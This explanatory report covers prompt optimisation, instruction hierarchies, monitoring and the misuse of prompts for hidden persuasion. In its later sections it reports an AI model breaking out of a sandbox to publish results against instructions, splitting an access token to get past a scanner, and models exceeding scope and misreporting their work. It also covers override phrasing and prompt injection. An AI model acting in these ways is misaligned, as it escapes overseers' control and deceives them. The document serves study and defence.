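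DSPy is a software framework for building programs out of language model calls and optimising their prompts. Its optimisers include GEPA, BootstrapFewShot and MIPROv2. BootstrapFewShot builds a set of worked examples to place in the prompt, while MIPROv2 searches for instructions and examples together. According to *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026), MIPROv2 in its heaviest setting starts with 18 candidate instructions and 18 sets of examples, which gives 324 possible pairs. MIPROv2 then uses the results so far to choose which pair to test next.

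### How much the search improves a prompt

Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2 raised it to 58.7. Using Qwen3 8B, Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with training the model's weights by GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used for advisors. GEPA averaged 54.9 with at most 7,051 runs per task, while GRPO averaged 48.9 with 24,000. GRPO scored higher only on a mathematics competition benchmark.

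Later tests suggest that the gain depends heavily on the model and the original prompt. The clearest example is HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) started from a prompt that asked Claude Haiku 4.5 for nothing but a structured answer, and GEPA raised the share of exactly correct answers from 19% to 54%. But in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) found that GEPA brought no improvement on HotpotQA with two recent open models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On mathematics problems, GEPA raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen's from 82.8% to 90.4%.

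The difference on HotpotQA probably arose because the optimised prompts made Claude Haiku 4.5 reason before answering, which the two open models already do by default. Han and Kim did not test the effect of reasoning separately. But *MAGE* (2026) reports that an unoptimised prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning scored 70.0% on a mathematics task and beat every optimiser of GEPA's type in the comparison. A developer should try such a prompt before running an optimiser.

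Part of a measured gain can also be luck. If an optimiser tests k new prompts on n validation tasks and none is truly better than the original, the best of them will still appear better by roughly

(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k),

where σ is the standard deviation of the differences in score on individual tasks. For GEPA's HotpotQA search with DeepSeek, n was 100, k was 9 and σ was 0.181, which gives 3.8 points. The chosen prompt led by only 1.3 points on the validation set and fell 0.8 points behind on new questions. In the mathematics search, the lead was 6.0 points, the formula gave 3.4, and 4.4 points of the lead remained on new problems. Giummarra and colleagues treat the formula as a rough guide only. With Qwen, a related optimiser called SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on its validation questions and still lost 3.2 on new ones.

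An optimiser can also worsen anything its score doesn't measure. Han and Kim's original prompt required an answer in JSON, a standard data format, "and nothing else". Nearly all the optimised prompts kept this requirement, but they made the model write out its reasoning first. With a limit of 200 tokens, 27.5% of the responses under GEPA's prompts stopped before reaching the answer. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens removed these failures and increased accuracy to 62%, though software that accepts only pure JSON would still reject many responses.

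When the requirement was made part of the score, so that any violation scored zero, the share of strictly valid outputs under GEPA's prompts rose from 19% to 74%, but accuracy fell from 54% to 47%. MIPROv2 made no progress under this rule, because the original prompt failed so often that nearly every score was zero.

### A fixed prompt against controllers that learn on the job

In *A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe*, Paul (2026) directly compared a fixed prompt with controllers that adapt during use. The controlled model was part of an agent, a program that lets a model use tools and work in several steps. Paul gave the controllers six settings: prompt style, tool use, past runs as examples, planning, checking, and the maximum number of steps. Each setting has three options, which gives 3⁶ = 729 configurations.

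One controller was a bandit, which estimates the reward of each configuration, usually picks the one with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. The other used REINFORCE, which makes a configuration more likely to be chosen again after it earns a high reward. The reward rose with success and compliance with rules, and fell with unsupported claims, token use and delay. Paul compared both controllers with random choice and with a fixed configuration that he picked by hand, using worked examples from DSPy's BootstrapFewShot.

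The 120 tasks were split equally among managing customer records with tools, writing Python functions and answering HotpotQA questions. Code checked every result. Paul's conclusion mentions three model providers, but OpenAI rejected his access key, so the experiments used three models from two providers. The table shows the share of successful runs.

| Task and model | Random | Fixed prompt | Bandit | REINFORCE |
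|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, Qwen2.5 7B | 56% | 56% | 64% | 68% |
| Tools, Claude Haiku | 64% | 96% | 60% | 62% |
| Tools, Claude Sonnet | 58% | 91% | 60% | 48% |
| Python, Qwen2.5 7B | 68% | 88% | 72% | 76% |
| Python, Claude Haiku | 94% | 88% | 93% | 95% |
| Python, Claude Sonnet | 95% | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Questions, Qwen2.5 7B | 12% | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| Questions, Claude Haiku | 22% | 39% | 24% | 23% |
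| Questions, Claude Sonnet | 34% | 53% | 30% | 30% |

The fixed prompt matched or beat the adaptive controllers in seven of the nine rows of results, although Paul writes that it did so everywhere. The exceptions were tools with Qwen and Python with Haiku. The Qwen figures come from only 25 runs each, and the fixed prompt's lead on the HotpotQA questions with that model is a single run. The fixed prompt also usually used fewer tokens. On the tool tasks with Haiku, for example, it used 285 tokens per run, while REINFORCE used 680.

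Paul attributes this to the controllers having too few runs for the number of choices. A learner that treats every configuration as a separate option needs on the order of 729 runs, and each controller had between 25 and 60. He therefore trained each controller twice on the tool tasks with Haiku, for 300 runs each time, which brought the total to 4,620 logged runs. Their success rate still averaged only 61% to 65%. In the last 50 runs, the bandit reached 68% and REINFORCE 74%, compared with 96% for the fixed prompt.

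This longer test doesn't settle the question, because it had only 300 runs for 729 configurations. To keep the bandit from getting stuck early, Paul set every initial estimate above the highest reward seen so far, so an untested configuration would normally look better than a tested one. After 300 runs, the bandit may therefore still have been trying new configurations and hardly have begun to use what it had learned. Its success rate was close to that of random choice, which is consistent with this explanation.

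The design of the choices probably mattered as much as their number. A third of the configurations give the model no tools, so it can never complete a tool task with them. Random choice can succeed at most about 67% of the time on those tasks, and with Haiku it reached 64%, so almost every configuration with tools must have worked. A controller that rated the 18 individual options could have learned quickly to leave the tools on, but one that rates 729 combinations has to learn separately that each of the 243 without tools fails.

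The fixed prompt also had advantages unrelated to being fixed. Paul chose a sensible configuration for it in advance and did not test that configuration without the examples, so DSPy's contribution is unclear. The scored runs appear to draw on 32 training tasks in each area. If DSPy's examples came from the same tasks, the prompt contained some of the answers. The results support Paul's advice to start from a good fixed prompt and adapt from there, but they are weak evidence that adaptation helps little.

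### When each input needs its own prompt

In the advisor experiments of Asawa and colleagues, advice written for each input did better than a fixed prompt. GEPA's fixed prompts did not improve tax calculations or translation and barely helped with personal preferences. GEPA had access to the scores as often as the advisors did, so a smaller budget does not explain its failure. The right instruction differed from user to user in the preference tests, whereas one configuration suited nearly all of Paul's tool tasks.

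Per-input guidance is also possible without training an advisor. In *Smarter by the Moment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write up to five guidelines for each new question, based on similar past questions that the controlled model had answered correctly or incorrectly. Their strongest comparison method inserted similar correct answers as examples, without guidelines. Adding guidelines improved results in 18 of 21 comparisons on writing database queries, but in only three of seven on medical diagnosis and three of seven on Python. In one HotpotQA test, adding them lowered accuracy from 62.7% to 50.6%.

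The researchers conclude that guidelines help most when the same kinds of errors recur. A static optimiser also reads failed runs, so it might correct recurring errors too, but the comparison did not include one.

A fixed prompt and a controller can also work together. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), one model reviews another's tool calls and sends back feedback. The prompt optimiser GEPA optimised the reviewer's prompt. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points on requests that needed a tool and 2.8 points on requests that didn't.

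### What each option costs

A search for a fixed prompt only has to be done once. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per task with Qwen3 8B, and Han and Kim got their gains with at most 500 calls per search. Training an advisor directly on a frontier model would take an estimated 32,000 calls, costing thousands of dollars. A loop in code needs no training, but it makes extra calls for every output that fails its check.

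The table compares total calls to the controlled model, assuming 7,000 calls for the search, 32,000 for training the advisor, and an average of two corrections per output for the loop.

| Outputs produced | Fixed prompt | Loop in code | Advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 3,000 | 33,000 |
| 10,000 | 17,000 | 30,000 | 42,000 |
| 100,000 | 107,000 | 300,000 | 132,000 |

Under these assumptions, the fixed prompt becomes cheaper than the loop after 3,500 outputs, and the advisor becomes cheaper than the loop after 16,000. The advisor also needs a call to its own, smaller model for each output, but using a cheaper controlled model during training makes its initial cost much lower.

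Calls also differ in length. In *Reinforced Agent*, GEPA's reviewer prompt had 1,599 tokens and the handwritten one had 358, and the operator pays for the extra tokens on every call. Optimised prompts can also lengthen the answers. In Han and Kim's HotpotQA test, the longest tenth of answers exceeded 85 tokens with the original prompt and 303 tokens with GEPA's.

Price matters only when choosing between options that meet the requirement. For example, no fixed prompt is known to make a model hit an exact word count every time, but a correction loop brought the strongest models close to doing so.

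### Constrained decoding for exact formats

Code or constrained decoding is sometimes a better way to get a particular output than a prompt. If software has to read the output, even a small deviation from the required format can make it useless. Han and Kim's original prompt asked for a single JSON object, but 90.4% of the HotpotQA responses failed a strict check, usually because the model had put formatting marks around an otherwise correct object. A few lines of code could remove those marks, and constrained decoding prevents the model from producing them.

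At each step, constrained decoding gives zero probability to every token that would break the format and rescales the rest. In the earlier film example, "good" had a probability of 0.30 and "bad" had 0.18. If the format allows only these two words, their probabilities become 0.30/0.48 = 0.625 and 0.18/0.48 = 0.375. The output is then certain to be one of the two words, but it may be the wrong one. A length limit can still cut off a JSON object before it is complete.

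A strict format can reduce the quality of the content. Han and Kim cite a 2024 comparison in which Tam and colleagues found that models reasoned significantly worse under format restrictions, and that stricter restrictions caused a larger decline. A developer can avoid much of this problem by letting the model reason freely and constraining only the final answer. This requires control over decoding, or a provider that offers the feature.

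### Activation steering for matters of degree

Activation steering is an option when the weights are open and the target is a matter of degree, such as formality. A developer runs the model on two sets of texts, for example formal and informal ones, and averages the model's intermediate values (activations) for each set. The difference between the averages is the steering vector. During generation, the program multiplies this vector by a number α and adds the result to the activations at one or more layers. The developer can change α by arbitrarily small amounts, which isn't possible with the wording of a prompt.

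Ordinary activation steering adds the same vector whatever the model is doing. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) treats this as the proportional term of a PID controller, with the model's layers in place of time steps. Ordinary steering therefore leaves a constant error when something keeps pushing the activations off target. The paper's method adds the integral and derivative terms.

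Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, object that this method is effectively open-loop, because it computes its corrections in advance. Their own method measures the trait inside the model during each run. At layer k, it adds

u = (β\* − v · z) K v,

where z is the current vector of intermediate values, v is the direction of the trait, β\* is the target strength and K is a matrix computed beforehand. K takes into account how a change at this layer will affect later ones. If the target is 5 and the current strength is 2, the error is 3. If the strength is already 4.5, the correction is only one sixth as large.

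This method uses feedback from an internal value rather than from the text. It comes with a bound on how far that value can be from its target, but the text can still sound too formal if the direction v captures formality poorly.

Steering methods also transfer badly between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One of them, DoLa, aims to make answers more factual by comparing the model's predictions at different layers. It had worked well on the first Llama models, but in these tests, on one measure of truthfulness, it improved two of ten models, left five unchanged and made three worse. The other two methods compress examples of a task, such as translating a word, into a vector, and their success also varied widely.

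None of these tests involved a graded trait like formality, so they are only indirect evidence about controlling such traits. Labelled examples in the prompt are easier to try than steering. Steering is worth testing when such examples fail, but the developer has to repeat the test for every model.

### Fine-tuning for stable behaviour

Fine-tuning suits behaviour that should stay the same across many uses. It needs access to the weights, but afterwards nobody has to supply a prompt each time, and the effect can't be lost during a long conversation. It can also produce better results, as direct training did in the translation test with an open model.

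Training the weights doesn't always work better than optimising the prompt. GEPA, a prompt optimiser, beat GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the weights, on five of six tasks with far fewer runs. Changing the weights can also damage unrelated abilities, and undoing the change takes longer than deleting a prompt. The choice of training method depends on the available data. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) describes direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on examples of preferred answers without a separate reward model.

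A task may also need a different program around the model. *FAPO* (2026), an automatic optimiser, tries to improve the prompts first and changes the program's sequence of steps only if that isn't enough. It changed the steps on two of six benchmarks.

### Which means to choose

| Situation | Choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One set of instructions suits all inputs, and examples can be scored | Ask for reasoning, then search for a fixed prompt | GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's average from 53.0 to 65.2 (Agrawal and colleagues); a plain request for reasoning beat similar optimisers in *MAGE* |
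| There are many possible settings but few runs to learn from | Start from a good fixed prompt | It beat both adaptive controllers in seven of nine comparisons (Paul) |
| Code can measure the requirement, and errors vary from text to text | Loop in code, after testing that the model responds to corrections | Final success ranged from 17.4% to 99.8% across 19 models (Jiang and colleagues) |
| Each user or input needs different advice, and the weights are closed | Trained advisor | With 100 users, the score was 0.85 with an advisor and 0.63 with a fixed prompt (Asawa and colleagues) |
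| Software must be able to read the output | Constrained decoding, applied after any reasoning | A prompt asking only for JSON failed a strict check on 90.4% of outputs (Han and Kim) |
| The target is a matter of degree, and the weights are open | Labelled examples, then activation steering tested on the same model | Examples brought Qwen3-4B's median formality error to 0.09 (Cheng and colleagues); a steering method helped only two of ten models (Da Silva and colleagues) |
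| The behaviour should stay the same, and the weights are open | Fine-tuning, compared with an optimised prompt | Training scored 42.4 and an advisor 39.0 on translation (Asawa and colleagues); GEPA beat training on five of six other tasks (Agrawal and colleagues) |
| Better prompts no longer help | Change the steps of the program | *FAPO* had to do this on two of six benchmarks |

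## Keeping control of a deployed model when instructions conflict

In the comparisons so far, one person or program wrote all the instructions, but a deployed model takes text from several parties at once. The company that trained it sets general rules, the company that runs the product (the operator) writes a system prompt, users type requests, and tools return documents, web pages and search results. No party controls the text that comes from the others. When instructions conflict, the operator needs to know whose the model will follow.

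### One sequence of tokens

The software around a chat model stores each message with a role, such as system, user or tool. Before the model runs, a template joins the messages into a single sequence, with special marker tokens at the boundaries between them. The model converts these markers into embeddings and processes them with the same weights as everything else. The attention formula doesn't reserve any attention weight for the system message or stop a later message from outweighing it. The model therefore has to learn during training to give priority to text that follows one kind of marker.

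*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the usual diagnosis that language models have no mechanism for telling instructions from data or for enforcing an order of priority. Strangers can exploit this by planting instructions in a document or web page that the model will read. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares language models to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. A well-built database program, by contrast, sends its commands and the customer's text separately, so a command typed into the "name" field never runs.

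### Ranking instructions by source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* proposed training models to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, summarise its ranking as system messages first, then user messages, then tool outputs. *The Instruction Hierarchy* trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts, first by having it imitate good answers and then by reinforcement learning from human feedback. For example, a system prompt might limit the model to cooking questions while the user asks for help with a tax return, and the model would be rewarded for declining.

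This training makes obedient answers more likely in conflicts that resemble the training examples. It doesn't give the system prompt a separate channel, so the model only tends to follow the ranking, and the strength of that tendency has to be measured. The 2026 paper on gravity-weighted training reports that no published method had trained more than three or four levels or made the penalty depend on how serious a violation is. It proposes a method with five levels.

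OpenAI publishes its intended ranking of policies and instructions in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each policy or instruction has an authority level, and the model should follow the higher one in a conflict. Neither developers nor users can override the hard rules, so the model should refuse to help anyone with a bomb. Many other policies are defaults. For example, the model normally avoids abusing the user, but it should write a comic insult for a user who asks for one.

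OpenAI revised the Model Spec in autumn 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the editions and found the order of authority essentially unchanged, with the Spec itself as the only source of top-level rules. One change matters for operators. The principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects moved from the top level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. An operator who wants it to hold whatever the user says should now write it into the system prompt as well. (Anthropic's corresponding document, the constitution for its Claude models, puts more emphasis on character and virtue than on rules, according to thezvi.)

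These documents describe how a model should behave. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the October 2025 edition of the Spec that model behaviour alone can't mitigate every risk and that the Spec is only one part of its safety strategy.

### How often the system prompt wins

Researchers test which instruction a model follows by giving it two that no answer can satisfy together. *Control Illusion* (2025), by Geng and colleagues, uses pairs such as "answer only in English" and "answer only in French". *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) gives a simplified example in which the system message requires at least 10 sentences and the user asks for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than 5. Either instruction is easy to follow on its own, so the length of the post shows which one had more influence. Some versions embed the constraint in a longer message or repeat the task in both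 messages.

Geng and colleagues concluded that separating system and user messages doesn't reliably establish which takes priority, even when the conflict is only about formatting. Laddha and colleagues report that Geng's team also found that a phrase such as "CEO requires" inside a user message, which any user can type, influenced the models more than the system role did.

Real users rarely contradict a system prompt so directly. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) therefore had a language model read an assistant's description and system prompt, then write natural messages that a poorly trained assistant might mishandle. Each message targets one rule without quoting it. This kind of test suits a customer-service product better because it covers users who ask for something forbidden without knowing that a rule exists.

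Neither design can show why a system prompt loses. Its position at the start, its system role and its wording, which often identifies it as policy, could each matter. Laddha and colleagues separated these factors by keeping the text of each instruction fixed and changing only how it reached the model. They used 1,080 scenarios, such as choosing which tool to call first, where to save a file or how to format an answer, and scored all the replies with code. In the main comparisons, each option came from each source equally often, so a model's preference for one option couldn't favour one source.

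In one scenario, five sources each specified a different style for the field names in a data file. Among them, the operator's policy specified names like accountName, the user asked for account-name, and a configuration file that the model had read through a tool specified ACCOUNT_NAME. Qwen3-8B reread the configuration file and followed it.

The experiments covered 14 open models with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters and produced almost 1.9 million scored replies. Most models ran both with and without "thinking" (written reasoning before the answer). The table shows results for three of the models, as percentages of the replies that followed one of the competing instructions.

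| Model | Operator's instruction, sent first, beats a later one | User's instruction beats a tool result's | Model follows priorities stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no thinking | 6.1% | 52.6% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking | 17.4% | 58.8% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no thinking | 14.7% | 59.9% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking | 11.7% | 64.7% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, no thinking | 41.5% | 76.2% | 93.9% |

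When instructions conflicted, every Qwen model failed to follow the operator's instruction most of the time, with or without thinking. The two gpt-oss models, open models that OpenAI trained to rank system messages over developer messages and both over user messages, followed it in most conflicts. Training models on this ranking therefore seems to help, although the two families differ in many other ways.

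The last column is the most useful for an operator. With thinking on, Qwen3.5-9B followed numbered priorities 91% of the time when the prompt stated them, but it put the operator's policy first only 12% of the time when the prompt didn't state that the policy took priority. Stating the order of priority is an easy improvement, but the data rule out 95% compliance for every model, even with only two levels of priority.

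The position of an instruction also mattered. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time, and this was also true inside the system prompt. When the lines were in separate messages, that rate fell by 20 to 61 percentage points, and most Qwen 3 and many Qwen 3.5 models usually followed the later message. If an operator keeps adding new rules to the bottom of a system prompt, the model may still follow an old, conflicting line at the top.

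In the tool and file tasks, the system role even seemed to hurt. Models followed the operator's policy less often when it was in the real system message than when the researchers sent the same text first as a user message labelled as operator policy. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points and was in the same direction for every model. But a user could type the same label, so if an operator moved the policy into a user message, nothing would distinguish it from a forgery.

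A model isn't always at fault when it follows the later of two conflicting instructions about field names. The later instruction can look like a correction, and a person given both might also follow it. The problem is that the operator wouldn't notice, since a search for typical phrases found that at most 2.9% of replies to a two-way conflict mentioned the conflict or hedged.

Testing two sources of instructions also can't fully predict what happens when a third is added. Forecasts of three- and five-way conflicts improved for every model when they accounted for whether each instruction came before or after the task. A developer who has tested the system prompt against user messages should test it again after adding a tool or a saved memory.

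### Figures for current commercial models

OpenAI reports much higher figures for its own recent models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of attempts by a user to override system or developer instructions, and OpenAI considers the test saturated. The attempts came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training. The result is good evidence that Astra resists this style of attack, but weaker evidence about how it handles an unintended contradiction between two documents.

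A model can also fail to follow an instruction when no other instruction conflicts with it. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says GPT-6.2 is better at following complicated instructions in ChatGPT*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 followed the instructions in 78.1% of especially challenging prompts, compared with 62.5% for GPT-6. OpenAI chose hard prompts, so ordinary requests probably fail much less often. But compliance figures for the same generation of models include both 62.5% and 99.99%, so a single figure means little without a description of the test.

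OpenAI added a similar caution to the Astra card on 9 September, noting that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

### Reliability over many turns

A model that follows a rule in almost every turn can still break it in most long conversations. If the model follows the rule with probability p in each turn, and the turns are independent, it follows it in all n turns with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.99 and n = 100, this is about 37%.

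| Rule kept in a single turn | Throughout 10 turns | Throughout 100 turns | Throughout 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

Adding rules, like adding turns, gives the model more chances to fail. Ten independent rules over 100 turns create 1,000 chances, so a model that has a 99% chance of following each rule on each turn will almost never follow all ten throughout the conversation.

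Real turns are not independent, so the true figure can be much better or much worse. Suppose a rule holds in 99% of all turns across many conversations of 100 turns. Every conversation might contain one violation, or 1% of conversations might break the rule in every turn while the other 99% never break it.

Failures probably cluster somewhat, because the model's replies become part of its input, and a reply that breaks a rule serves as an example for the next reply. Some topics also make a rule harder to keep, and a user who raises such a topic tends to stay on it. With clustering, more conversations have no failures than the table implies, but the rest have more failures each.

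Reliability may also decline as the text grows. Yu and colleagues proved that a prompt's average influence on an answer fades as the answer becomes much longer than the prompt. OpenAI found in 2026 that its models were "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts" (long runs of autonomous work), and that training them specifically to remember instructions helped.

A short test can miss such a decline. In a hypothetical 100-turn conversation, the chance of a violation rises steadily from 0.1% in the first turn to 1.9% in the last. A test of the first ten turns would find the rule kept 99.8% of the time. If that rate held for all 100 turns, about 83% of conversations would have no violations, but the correct figure is again about 37%.

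Users who want to get past a rule reword their request after each refusal, which is another reason to doubt the simple sum. OpenAI accounts for this when it tests Astra against attempts to obtain harmful help over several turns. If a test allows n attempts, Astra passes only if all n fail.

An operator can avoid assuming independence by testing whole conversations of realistic length and counting those with no violations. The number of tests still limits how low a violation rate the operator can claim. If 1% of conversations contained a violation, 300 randomly chosen ones would all be clean about 5% of the time, so 300 clean tests support a claim that the rate is below roughly 1%, but not a lower figure.

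### A public post against instructions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a real case of conflicting instructions. An internal model built to work alone for long periods was competing in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but under the contest's instructions, entrants submit a pull request, or proposed change, on the public site GitHub.

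The model followed the contest's instructions. It was working in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access, and spent an hour finding a weakness that let it reach GitHub, where it opened a pull request. OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cite it.

The intended ranking places a contest's instructions below those of the person assigning the work. The text was ordinary, non-hostile documentation that the model had good reason to read. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model had lost track of the limit or given it too little weight.

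Earlier models that tried the contest found no way out of the sandbox and gave up on the pull request, according to OpenAI. This implies that the sandbox, rather than the written limit, had stopped them. The sandbox failed once a more persistent model looked for a weakness.

In a second case, the same model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt because it detected an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two pieces and had its program join them while running, so the scanner never processed the whole token. The model wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it did this to get around the scanner.

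OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, though the company gives no rates. It judged the actions they missed to be of low severity.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and authorised scope

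Two months later, a similar weakness led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI announced the decision on 28 September 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The scope of a task is what the user has allowed the model to do, explicitly or by implication.

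Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in tests the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had or hadn't done. It had also become less "lazy", meaning less likely to stop when a task got difficult. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI finds it hard to balance this persistence against safety. A model that keeps trying after a software error can also go past a limit if it treats the limit as another obstacle.

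These reports show that the model exceeded its scope too often for OpenAI to release it, but not how often. The problem doesn't grow with every new version. OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Terra, a smaller model released in October, is more likely to stay within scope than its predecessor (Help Net Security, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*, 2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. According to its system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. An operator should therefore use its tool logs, not its summary, to find out what it did.

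### What to write and what to enforce

A prompt changes how likely a model is to attempt an action, while a permission determines whether the action can take effect. For example, a model without a GitHub account can still write a pull request but can't publish it. The choice between a prompt and a permission depends on whether the operator can tolerate the expected number of violations, which is roughly the number of uses multiplied by the prompt's failure rate.

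If a shop's assistant handles 10,000 conversations a month and breaks each of its written rules in 0.1% of them, it breaks each rule in ten conversations a month. Ten curt replies do little damage, so a prompt is enough to enforce a rule about sounding friendly. But if the rule is never to refund more than £50, ten large refunds could be expensive, so the payment system should block them whatever the model requests. The prompt should still state the limit, because otherwise the assistant will promise customers refunds that the system then blocks.

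| Requirement | Role of the prompt | Limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly tone, level of detail | Sufficient, with occasional sampling | None needed |
| Output of a fixed length or format | Describes it | An acceptance check in code |
| Results posted only to Slack | Explains where to post | An account for Slack and no other service |
| No refunds above £50 | Lets the model tell customers | A cap in the payment system |
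| No deletion without consent | Asks the model to check first | A person's approval unlocks the command |
| No advice on a certain topic | States the topic and gives examples | A classifier, which will also make errors |
| Staying within the scope of a task | Lists what the user has allowed | Restricted tools and files, and monitoring of the whole run |

Code can enforce the requirements in the middle rows exactly, because each concerns a definite action. The requirements in the last two rows depend on meaning, so the outside check also makes errors and can only reduce failures, not eliminate them.

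A small change to the software can make some written instructions much stronger. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes sample prompts that tell the model to keep working under reasonable, reversible assumptions, but to check with the user before any irreversible or destructive action. An application can enforce the check by withholding the necessary credentials until the user clicks a button.

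Multiplying the failure rates of the model and the sandbox gives an estimate of how often a forbidden action will succeed, provided the attempts are accidental. If the model attempts the action once in 100 runs and the sandbox has a fault that lets one attempt in 1,000 through, the action should succeed once in 100,000 runs. This estimate doesn't apply to a model that spends an hour looking for the fault, because each attempt then depends on what the model learned from earlier ones.

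Monitoring helps only if someone can act on it in time. On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to work offline. Mint reports that the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. That may be soon enough to limit a long intrusion, but it is too late to stop a payment or a public post, which takes seconds.

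OpenAI has since moved further towards enforced limits. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says the company can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm during research. It adds that the July attack by OpenAI's own agents on the software platform Hugging Face showed why the company shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone either. OpenAI now combines restricted privileges, virtual machines and a network perimeter around the whole cluster, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

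Few operators need that much protection, and every limit hinders some legitimate work. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor for long-running models deliberately cautious and has been adjusting it since then to interrupt people less often.

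## How control by prompt can be misused

An operator can protect its system prompt from users and web pages and then use that same prompt against the users. The argument that prompts make this easy rests on three premises:

1. A method for steering a model works the same way whatever the aim.
2. The steerer needs only ordinary access to the model, not its weights.
3. The people who read the output don't see the prompt behind it.

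If all three premises hold, anyone who can reach an audience through a model can influence that audience without the audience knowing. Each premise has a common reply: training makes models refuse some aims, the companies that host models can monitor their use, and operators can publish their prompts for inspection.

### Selling whatever the prompt names

A readout or score sets the goal for the loops and advisors in earlier sections. If the score is 1 when a customer buys and 0 otherwise, an advisor learns to sell through the same procedure that taught another advisor to correct tax calculations.

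In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether models would promote products picked at random. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of five frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. The last column of the table takes the books each participant named as promoted and gives the average share that were sponsored, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

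| How the software promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

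Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference unless the prompt told the model to persuade. The five models did not differ significantly. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and often added caveats to the others. Caveats and flat descriptions of the other books predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than praise did. This link may not be causal, because the models chose their own tactics. A customer cannot easily tell a lukewarm description of a book from honest advice.

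The stakes were low, and 61% to 70% of participants in every condition took a dollar when the researchers offered it in place of the book. Salvi and colleagues argue that the persuaded participants had real conviction, because they kept their books as often as the others did. But most people in every group evidently cared little about their choice, and they might be harder to steer when buying a car. On the other hand, a real advertiser would match products to customers, which could make the steering more effective.

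### How much a prompt adds to persuasion

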